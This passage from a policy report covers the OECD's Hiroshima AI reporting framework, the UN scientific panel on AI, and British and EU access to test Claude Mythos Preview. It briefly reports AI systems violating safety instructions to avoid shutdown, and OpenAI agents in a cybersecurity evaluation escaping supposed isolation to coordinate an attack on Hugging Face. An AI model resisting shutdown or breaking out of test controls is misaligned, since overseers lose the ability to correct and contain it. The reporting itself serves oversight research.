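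The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, lists the code's 11 actions in *Hiroshima AI Process*. Under the code, organisations should look for risks during development and for vulnerabilities after release, report publicly on their systems, share information, adopt risk management policies and secure their systems. They should also help people recognise AI-generated content, invest in safety research, apply AI to global problems, support technical standards and take care over the data they use.

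A company could endorse all 11 actions without showing that it had carried out any of them. Italy took up this problem when it chaired the G7 in 2024. At Trento that March, ministers agreed to find ways to monitor how organisations that volunteered to apply the code were doing so, and the G7's digital working group gave the task to the OECD. The OECD tested a draft of the reporting framework between 9 July and 6 September with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The ten included four EU members (Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain), as well as Switzerland and the UK.

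AI companies helped write the questions that they would later answer. Business at OECD (2025), which represents companies in the OECD's work, described the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers". A task force of 17 organisations advised on the framework, and at least five were from the EU: Mistral, the Italian companies iGenius and Leonardo, the French testing laboratory LNE, and SaferAI in Paris. The companies' involvement is a reason to examine what the questions leave out, although few developers would have answered a voluntary questionnaire that they considered unworkable.

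The European Commission's contribution is much harder to establish. The EU takes part in the G7, so the Commission presumably had a say in the code and the questionnaire. But the G7's summary of the 2024 work credits the membership as a whole, the Italian presidency, the OECD and outside experts. It does not identify who proposed any of the questions, and it does not describe a separate role for Germany either.

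France's role is clearer. The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, and introduced version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, while France chaired the G7. Italy and France could shape the agenda because they held the presidency, which every G7 member holds in turn and which does not require an unusually strong scientific community or any capacity to test models.

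### What the OECD asks

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections, each linked to particular actions in the code. The table summarises the framework.

| Section | Questions | What organisations describe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How they classify risks, test systems before release, and use incident reports and outside experts |
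| 2. Managing risks and securing information | 8 | How they act on test results, protect privacy and copyright, and keep model weights safe from theft |
| 3. Transparency | 5 | What they publish about capabilities, limitations, test results and training data |
| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | How they fit AI risk into company management, train staff, and record and share incidents |
| 5. Authenticating content | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated material |
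| 6. Safety research | 4 | What they invest in safety, security, fairness and reducing social or environmental harm |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | How they support AI education, social benefits and the UN's development goals |

Almost all the questions are about practices, so an organisation can answer them without giving any test results. For example, a developer that had run AISI's simulated network attack on its own model could truthfully write that it tests for hacking ability without saying how often the model succeeded. The third section covers which results the organisation publishes elsewhere, but the organisation does not have to repeat them.

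Version 2.0 replaces many open questions with tick-box lists, usually followed by a request for details. The OECD now marks each question as relevant to model developers, application developers (who build products on top of models) or deployers (who put the products to use). It also asks about AI agents, for example whether staff can interrupt an agent or limit the tools it uses. One new question and one new tick-box are based on commitments companies made at the New Delhi summit about publishing statistics on AI use and testing models in less common languages.

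The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now lets organisations tick a box for external frameworks and reports when they describe how they classify risks. The OECD's examples include the International AI Safety Report and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives both documents some recognition among companies outside Europe and Canada. But the list also includes American and international standards, and a company can tick the box without naming either document.

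The OECD also asks whether any national AI safety or security institutes took part in testing. A European official could not tell from a "yes" which institute or model was involved, whether the testing took place before release, or what the testers found. Organisations could volunteer these details when they answer a later question about how they decide to release a system.

### What the OECD checks

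The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. In the rules accompanying its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD committed to checking that each organisation is from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, but OECD staff do not assess their substance.

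Participants appear on the OECD's website under what it calls the HAIP Brand, after the initials of the Hiroshima AI Process. The brand shows customers only that a company has filled in the form. The OECD says explicitly that the listing does not endorse an organisation's practices or systems, or certify that the organisation complies with the code.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the listing for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. It does not routinely look for such cases, so someone else would probably have to bring it the evidence. This might be an employee if the claim is about a company's internal committees, but would more likely be a researcher or an institute that had tested the model if the claim is about what the model can do.

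### Who has reported

When the framework opened, seven Japanese and six American companies had committed to take part, but no European ones had, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Three organisations from the EU had joined by the time the first 19 reports were published in April 2025, according to the list in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Six more reports followed later that year. The table counts every report on the OECD's website at 30 November 2026.

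| Organisation's country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| **EU total** | **4** | **13** |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

The EU's share rose from 16 to 37 per cent, almost entirely because of France. The French organisations are Artefact, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, Zaion and RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. The other EU organisations in 2026 are the advertising company Criteo (listed under Luxembourg), MGOIT (Romania) and the consultancy Data Privacy and AI (Germany). Milestone (Denmark) and KYP.ai (Germany) reported only in 2025.

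No Italian organisation has submitted a report, although the framework began under Italy's presidency. No British or Swiss organisation has submitted one either, although some from both countries took part in the 2024 pilot.

None of the European reporters develops frontier models. Mistral helped to design the questionnaire and was one of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete version 2.0 when the OECD (2026) launched it. Six months later, only about 20 of those organisations had published a report. Mistral had not, and neither had the French companies Capgemini, H Company and Sopra Steria, or Amazon, which had reported in 2025. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges but published a report.

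Mistral's absence is awkward for European diplomacy. A French or EU official who urges American developers to be more open can cite a report from a French transport operator, but not one from Mistral, the company most like those developers. Meta and xAI have neither pledged nor reported, although Meta was also on the task force.

Chinese developers cannot take part in the reporting framework. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisations must be from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that follows the OECD's AI recommendation. The paper also found it unclear whether companies in Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus qualify, although those countries' governments support the Hiroshima process.

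The OECD invited organisations to report by 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next analysis. It posted 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November, but by the end of that month its page of reports mentioned no analysis of them. The main result of the 2026 round so far is the change in who took part. Nineteen organisations reported for the first time, including the Canadian model developer Cohere. Nine of the 25 that reported in 2025 had not returned, although the rules require a new report every 12 months.

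### Two meanings of high risk

The 2025 questionnaire first asked each organisation how it defines or classifies AI risks, including "unreasonable" ones. Most organisations published their answers under the title *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*.

OpenAI (2025) answered that it tracks several categories of risk under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It uses a scorecard to rate what a model can do and how much risk remains after safeguards. If a model's capability score is "High", OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

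Milestone (2025), which makes software for video cameras, reported that it classifies risks by their potential effects on security, safety, society and human rights, and by the definitions in the EU's AI Act. It gives priority to "High Risk AI" that could affect people, and documents its assessments and countermeasures in an internal tool.

The two companies use "high" to mean different things. OpenAI's score describes a model's abilities, while the AI Act's high-risk category depends mainly on how people use a system. Software that identifies people in camera footage can be high-risk under the Act even if its underlying model is unremarkable, and a model with a "High" score for its knowledge of biology might not be part of any high-risk system. Counting each company's high risks therefore would not show which company is more dangerous.

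The answers are still somewhat useful. A city buying camera software learns that Milestone works with the EU's legal categories and keeps records, which the city could ask to see before signing a contract. A regulator learns that OpenAI links safeguards to capability levels and can check whether the company publishes a score for each new model.

Neither answer shows whether the company applied its method correctly. To check an OpenAI score, an outsider would need to test the model, ideally before release and without some of its safeguards. Checking Milestone's classifications would require the records in its internal tool and some knowledge of how customers use the product. Governments that can't test models can still do the second kind of check if they have the legal power to demand documents, as the EU does for some AI systems and models.

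Anthropic (2025) answered the question with one sentence that directs readers to its Transparency Hub, a section of its website. It refers to the hub in 36 of its 39 answers. The hub links to a long system card with test results, and copying everything into the form would have added little new information, so Anthropic was not necessarily being secretive. But the company can update its website at any time, so the report does not preserve what Anthropic told the G7 in April 2025. A researcher who wants to know whether its practices have changed needs an archived copy of the hub.

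European organisations do not all classify risks the same way. Data Privacy and AI (2025) follows the AI Act step by step, covering first whether a system involves a prohibited practice, then whether it is high-risk, then whether it carries a systemic risk. But KYP.ai (2025), also from Germany, uses a definition of risk from America's NIST, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences.

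### The OECD's analysis of the first reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the first round for the OECD. Its abstract gives the number of organisations as 20, but the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives it as 25. The correct figure is 20, because the OECD had published 20 reports when the analysis came out on 25 September 2025. The next report, Milestone's, arrived in October, and 25 is the total for the whole year.

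The analysis found that organisations assess risk in very different ways. Large technology companies focused more on risks that could affect society as a whole, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Many organisations used adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and some used AI tools to test other AI systems.

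Companies that sell to consumers often publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses tend to share this information through contracts. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, adds that most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar technical tools. An earlier OECD summary, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, describes openness about training data as inconsistent.

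Some participants found the exercise more useful inside the company than outside it. To complete the form, their technical, legal and executive teams had to agree on who was responsible for what. This benefit is plausible and does not depend on anyone reading the finished report.

The evidence for some of the other findings is weaker. The OECD reported that investment in AI safety was growing and that governance efforts were expanding, but this was the first round of reports, so there was no earlier round to compare it with. The 20 organisations had also volunteered, so they probably took risk management more seriously than those that did not take part. Their reports are reasonable evidence of which methods willing companies use, but not of how common those methods are across the industry.

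The analysis also gives some evidence of the EU's influence. The OECD named the AI Act, along with its own AI principles, as a framework that organisations use to classify risks. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that companies emphasised EU legislation. As with the Code of Practice, this influence probably reflects the EU's market and legal powers more than its part in the Hiroshima process.

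### Criticisms and replies

Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. Their main criticism is that readers cannot easily compare the reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models.

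They also found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and many did not separate what they already did from what they planned. Questions worded as "Does your organization do X?" contributed to this by inviting short, reassuring answers. Some of the most closely watched developers gave less detail than smaller companies and relied on links to their own policy documents.

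Awareness of the framework was also limited. About half of those surveyed had heard of it but did not know it in detail. Awareness in the wider industry may well be lower, because Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, which probably reached people with more interest in AI policy than most. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the original task force had submitted a report.

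(Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one of its authors later joined Amazon's cloud business. The criticisms apply to these companies as much as to anyone else.)

Version 2.0 addresses part of this criticism. Tick-boxes let readers count how many model developers use outside testers, for example, and the separate roles should spare a small company that only uses models from explaining how it trains them. But the OECD did not require test scores or independent audits. It added fields where organisations can name the tools and metrics they use, but naming a metric does not disclose the result. Ticking a box also takes less effort than describing a practice, so the new reports may be easier to compare without being more reliable.

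Participants object strongly to proposals for ranking the reports. They told the OECD that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. The concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness in a voluntary report would score worse than one that omits it. But Bogen and colleagues point out that without some way of comparing reports, a company with unusually good practices gains little from publishing them. Independent checks would ease this conflict by making it riskier to hide a weakness. They would cost money, though, and require access to company records or models, which the OECD does not have.

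Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could give companies credit for good reports when they award contracts or funding. European governments could try this without waiting for the rest of the G7. It would work only if the credit depended on the content of a report, because otherwise companies could earn it with perfunctory answers.

CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a meaningful step towards accountability but argued that voluntary commitments cannot protect human rights. In June 2025 it urged G7 leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. The EU has already done this to some extent through the AI Act. Voluntary reports are still useful to European governments, partly because they are public, whereas much of what companies tell regulators is confidential. They also cover organisations whose systems fall outside the Act's strictest rules.

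### The Évian summit

At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders said that they would use the results of the Hiroshima process to build trust in AI. That December, their ministers recognised the reporting framework and called for continued participation. The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris less than three weeks before the leaders met at Évian in June 2026, so France had a new version to present as host. But Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' texts from Évian did not mention the process.

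The omission suggests that the process mattered less to leaders than to the ministers and officials who ran it. The leaders adopted nine declarations, and their discussions of AI covered child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The omission is more significant because the questionnaire covers similar ground to the discussion of incidents. It does not mean that the G7 has abandoned the framework, and the OECD received more reports in 2026 than in the year before.

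France also invited AI executives to Évian, where leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure with technology companies over lunch. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Salesforce were invited, and each company or its parent had filed a Hiroshima report. Meta and Mistral were also invited, although neither had filed one.

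## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that AI needed a scientific body like the UN's climate panel. The UN General Assembly created such a body two years later, after negotiations that Spain helped lead. Ten of the panel's 40 members come from EU countries, but only about half of them work for EU institutions, and neither co-chair is European.

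### From von der Leyen's speech to resolution 79/325

Von der Leyen wanted scientists, technology companies and independent experts to advise governments together on the risks and benefits of AI. France and Canada had proposed a similar panel in 2018. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023, which also recommended a scientific panel, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The United Nations traces the panel to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement from its 2024 Summit of the Future. Von der Leyen's speech gave the idea support from Brussels, but this history does not show that the speech decided the outcome.

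Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on how the panel would work, and the European Union thanked both countries in its *EU statement* of September 2025. European researchers also sent in proposals. *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) answered a UN questionnaire for the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden. In Britain, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested letting an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes, to balance independence with political legitimacy.

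Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments argued most about their own influence over the panel. Oweke negotiated for 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. The Global North "fervently opposed" any such channel of influence.

The northern position mostly prevailed. Governments do not approve the panel's reports, and the Secretary-General proposed the members. This is some evidence that European governments can help shape an agreed text on AI science even if they cannot test frontier models. But Oweke does not separate Europe from the rest of the Global North, and Spain, as a facilitator, presumably could not press its own case very hard.

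The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. To reach consensus, governments settled for what Oweke calls a vague resolution, which did not specify how the panel would set its rules and working methods. A plenary of governments decides such matters for the climate panel, but the AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write and apply the rules themselves.

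### The vote and the members

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Several UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Guterres recommended 40 on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, as Desmarais reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and the EU members that voted were in favour, while 72 UN members recorded no vote.

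The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote came in the same month that the International AI Safety Report appeared without American backing. Two Americans still sit on the UN panel, because members serve in a personal capacity and do not need their governments' endorsement. Their three-year terms run until 11 February 2029.

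Desmarais counts 12 Europeans, including a Russian and a Turkish member. The other ten come from nine EU countries, so EU nationals make up 25 per cent of the panel. Desmarais's list omits Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who is British.

The share is smaller when counted by employer. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers, lists the employers of Korhonen, Sankowski and Schölkopf. For the other seven, the table shows the organisation most closely associated with their recent public work, which may have changed since they joined the panel.

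| Member | Country | Main employer | Employer's base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind | UK, owned by a US company |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | Belgium | University of Vienna | EU |
| Anna Korhonen | Finland | University of Cambridge | UK |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Princeton University | US |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta | US |
| Román Orús | Spain | Donostia International Physics Center; Multiverse Computing | EU |
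| Johanna Pirker | Austria | Graz University of Technology | EU |
| Piotr Sankowski | Poland | University of Warsaw; IDEAS Research Institute | EU |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce | US |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Germany | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems | EU |

On this count, three of the ten work for American companies, two for universities outside the EU, and five, an eighth of the panel, for EU organisations. Other members also work outside their country of nationality. The Egyptian member, Mennatallah El-Assady, for example, works at ETH Zurich in Switzerland.

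Oweke reports that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms but does not name them. Barral, Nickel and Savarese are probably three of the four. This complicates the EU's position, because its diplomats have pressed the panel about members' links to technology companies, yet most of the members with the closest links seem to come from EU countries.

Governments also tend to treat members as national representatives, regardless of the panel's rules. ELLIS described Korhonen as "representing Finland". Poland's delegate told the General Assembly that Poland was proud to have a citizen on the panel, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Such pride is harmless, but a member who took it as an instruction would damage the panel's independence and do little for Poland.

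European governments have also supported the panel. Germany and Spain are two of its four donors, alongside Japan and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. The members held their only in-person working retreat in Madrid in April 2026, and Bengio told the General Assembly that it had been crucial to finishing the report on time.

### The July 2026 report

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its report on 1 July. In about three months the members held more than 60 online meetings as well as the Madrid retreat. They divided into seven working groups, one for each area of the report:

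- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel was more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, concluding that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The resolution limits the panel to non-military subjects, so the panel left out the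 military aspects of chemical and biological misuse.

A case study of hacking covers Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla's use of advanced models helped raise the number of security fixes in its Firefox browser from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The panel calls this a 1,000 per cent surge, although the increase in its own figures is at least 1,300 per cent. Its executive summary also states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body of the report gives a figure of roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only and compared with 1940.

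Neither slip changes a main conclusion, but outside reviewers might have caught both. The panel does not yet regularly consult experts beyond its own members, whereas the International AI Safety Report goes through two rounds of review.

The most widely reported figures were the American and Chinese shares of computing power, about 75 and 15 per cent, which UN News (2026) repeated. The panel also reports that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The only European company it singles out as dominant is ASML, which makes the lithography machines used to produce advanced chips. ASML's position gives Europe some leverage over the supply of AI hardware, but this is unrelated to assessment or testing.

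The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that countries without their own AI infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing the chance to shape governance frameworks and influence global standards. This bears directly on whether assessment can replace testing. Taken at face value, the warning supports the dependence hypothesis, and it comes from people whose own work is assessment. But its only cited source is a review of AI literacy programmes in the Global South, which is weak support for a claim about testing and diplomacy. The panel's account of the testing problem itself is firmer. Government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share, so assurance that a model is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill".

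### Why the panel makes no recommendations

The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In June 2026, developing countries asked the co-chairs whether the report would contain concrete recommendations, while India urged them to stay out of policy. Bengio answered that recommendations would quickly politicise the panel and make it harder to stick to the evidence. He said it was governments' job to weigh that evidence against national values and preferences.

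The panel has a good reason to avoid recommendations, and doing so probably helped members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran to sign the same document. But recommendations are hard to avoid. The report says that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and that agentic AI "demands action". A government that disagreed with those sentences could fairly call them recommendations.

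The panel returned to AI agents in September 2026. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel found that the incident exposed weaknesses in network isolation, the handling of login credentials, and the monitoring and training of agents, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

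Two months is fast for a panel of 40 people, and much faster than an annual report. By then the evaluator METR had investigated. In its August 2026 account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The panel could give such findings a wider audience and a UN endorsement, but someone with access to the records had to produce them first, which fits the idea that assessment and testing complement each other.

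### The EU at the Geneva dialogue

The panel presented its report at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Estonia's UN ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the Dialogue with El Salvador's.

In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official speaking for the EU and its member states, asked for discussions to rest on "a credible, independent scientific baseline". He argued that governments were basing policy on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and that political debate was outpacing the evidence. He added that the panel had to be free of any external pressure or influence.

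Viola wanted policy to rest only on evidence that was rigorous, peer-reviewed, independent and internationally validated. Much of the evidence on frontier AI does not meet that standard. The panel's case study of hacking relies partly on Anthropic's account of its own model, and many of its other sources are preprints that no journal has reviewed. If governments took the EU's wording literally, they would have little evidence to act on for the newest risks, which is the evidence dilemma the panel describes.

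In the statement, Viola mentioned the EU's supercomputers, its plans for more computing capacity and its experience of making AI rules, which suggests the EU saw these as what it could offer. He sensibly did not mention the European scientists on the panel, because claiming them would have undercut his demand for independence. He also did not ask for access to frontier models, though he said recent developments had shown the importance of sharing information quickly.

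There is little sign that the EU's requests changed the panel's plans. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), from the General Assembly briefing on 19 June, suggested nine subjects for short reports between the annual ones. The panel plans briefs on only two of them, the environment and the effects on children. The EU may not have influenced either choice, since the co-chairs said at the same briefing that members had already discussed the environment and child safety. The EU's other suggestions included cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors, on which European governments badly needed more information that summer.

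Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before Geneva, other governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, whereas most other groups put safety first. A call for independent science is easy to support but does not give a developing country computing power or trained staff. The EU might win more support for its view of AI risk by also offering some of these.

### Criticism of the panel's independence

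The sharpest criticism came from Europe. On 8 July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it protects its independence from companies or governments. The five researchers were not opponents of the project. They work at the Umeå lab that had advised on the panel's design, and Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

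Tucker and colleagues object first that the panel names its donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and that it publishes no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, keeps a searchable database of such declarations. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have found no evidence of improper influence, but they want disclosure so that the public does not have to simply trust that the panel is independent.

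Their second complaint is that the report hides disagreement. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and dispute, but the report describes a broad consensus and adds only that no member endorses every point. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, had more or less conceded this when she told the General Assembly that a text acceptable to 40 scientists would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

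The critics also accuse the panel of inconsistency, because it criticises developers for assessing their own models yet takes many of its claims about capabilities from developers or organisations close to them. The hacking case study supports this criticism. Another of their examples, the estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months, is less convincing, because METR, an independent non-profit, produced much of the underlying research. METR does depend on developers for some of its access, so the critics' term "developer-adjacent" has some justification.

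Finally, Tucker and colleagues ask why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act. They suspect that the emphasis reflects the research interests of the panel's best-known members. The report does cover discrimination, deepfakes, children's safety and neglected languages at some length, which weakens the complaint about balance. But the panel has not explained how it ranked its subjects, so readers cannot check whether members' interests shaped the emphasis.

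The co-chairs had answered some of these points in June, when the EU asked about conflicts of interest and disagreements. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa described continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality rules and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. Bengio said every member could approve the final text or have a disagreement recorded at the end. No member asked for a disagreement to be recorded, and no single member could block the report.

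These answers show that the panel has safeguards, but not how well they work. Members disclose their interests to one another, which does not help a reader find out whether an employee of Google or Meta worked on the passage about market concentration. The lack of recorded dissent could mean that members really agreed, or that they negotiated the text until it contained nothing worth objecting to. The panel has a better case for its independence from governments. According to its report, members had full discretion over the content, and drafting staff answer to the members on substance and to the UN on administrative matters.

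The critics propose a published method for reaching conclusions, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding so that no donor can be linked to a particular report. Pooled funding would directly affect Germany and Spain, which could contribute to a common fund without earmarking their money and lose only some visibility. Doing so would also defend the panel's independence more persuasively than another statement in favour of it.

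Other critics objected to the report's substance. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) agreed with one statement in the report, that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, but faulted the report for obscuring who makes those decisions. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) criticized the UN's wider plans for AI.

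### Two reports, one chair

Bengio took up his UN post nine days after publishing the second International AI Safety Report. He was still promoting that report in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and promised to keep supporting such work, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). He therefore leads both main international assessments of AI risk.

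He has the final say on the International AI Safety Report, but at the UN he shares the chair with Ressa, had no formal power to appoint the other members, and cannot publish without broad agreement among them. A finding from the earlier report gains what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy when the UN panel supports it, because people from 37 countries have then accepted it, including some whose governments distrust work from London or Montreal.

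When the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeats a finding from the International AI Safety Report, the finding gains much less credibility than if the panel had reached it independently. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report at least seven times, including for the evidence dilemma and the point about developer goodwill. Its reference list contains the report twice, under separate numbers, so a reader who skims the notes could mistake one source for two. Both panels also draw on the same small group of developers and evaluators. A minister who reads both documents may think that two groups of scientists reached the same view separately, although the second relied to some extent on the first one's report.

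The overlap has practical benefits. Participants at the July 2026 meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw views of AI risk converging across international forums, partly because of these two reports. Negotiators who agree on the problem can spend their time on what to do about it. But because one person is in charge of both reports, a successful attack on his judgement would damage both, and critics already suspect that the UN panel's priorities are too close to those of its leading members. Washington has also rejected both reports, so the second does not make up for the first one's main political weakness.

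The next UN report should appear in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. A third International AI Safety Report, if there is one, could appear around the same time. European governments that want the two reports to count as separate opinions could ask for a different chair for the third edition, and for each panel to disclose which of its findings rely on the other's work.

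## Who could test Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

By the end of May 2026, Britain's AISI had tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and no EU authority had reported testing either. The European Commission had met Anthropic at least four times and received a good deal of information about the model. Neither EU law nor scientific assessment explains why AISI got access. Its record as a tester probably explains part of it, but the public evidence is not enough to distinguish the effect of that record from the effect of Britain's security ties with the United States.

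### Anthropic's limited release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company concluded that this ability would help attackers as well as defenders. It announced the model on 7 April but withheld it from general release, which its own safety policy did not require.

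Selected partners could use the model, but only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Anthropic and eleven other launch participants, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Agence France-Presse reported that none of these was from outside the US, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*.

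These partners wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own software, whereas AISI wanted to test the model itself. European officials asked for both kinds of access that spring, often together, but the UK had only testing access, which belonged to AISI and did not extend to British companies. IEP Bocconi's *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* recounts that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, complained that British banks could not use Mythos.

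Anthropic's outside testers included two American non-profits, METR and Epoch AI, and "government organizations" that the system card does not name. They examined cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes AISI as the only non-American body that could judge the model's safety.

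### AISI's staff, money and record

The British government set up AISI's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, in 2023. In February 2025 it gave the institute its present name and narrowed its remit to exclude bias and freedom of speech. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the institute was also to work with the national security community and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

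The AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, according to its *About* page. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI.

The AI Office has more than 125 staff and its own safety unit, according to The Decoder. But it had serious trouble hiring in autumn 2025, when several leadership posts were empty and EU pay scales left little room to compete with companies. AISI can offer technical experts double the normal civil service salary because the UK government counts the cost as research spending, Tech Policy Press reports. The AI Office hires its specialists on one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total. In late April 2026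 it still had no lead scientific adviser, a post it had advertised in late 2024. The EU had also put out a €9 million tender for outside evaluations, which is useful but a fraction of AISI's annual spending.

By The Decoder's count, AISI had tested at least 16 models by April, three of them before their public launch. A later CEPA article puts the number at more than 30 and lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. AISI has no power to demand a model or stop a release, so it relies on companies' interest in hearing about such problems before their customers do.

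### The April evaluation

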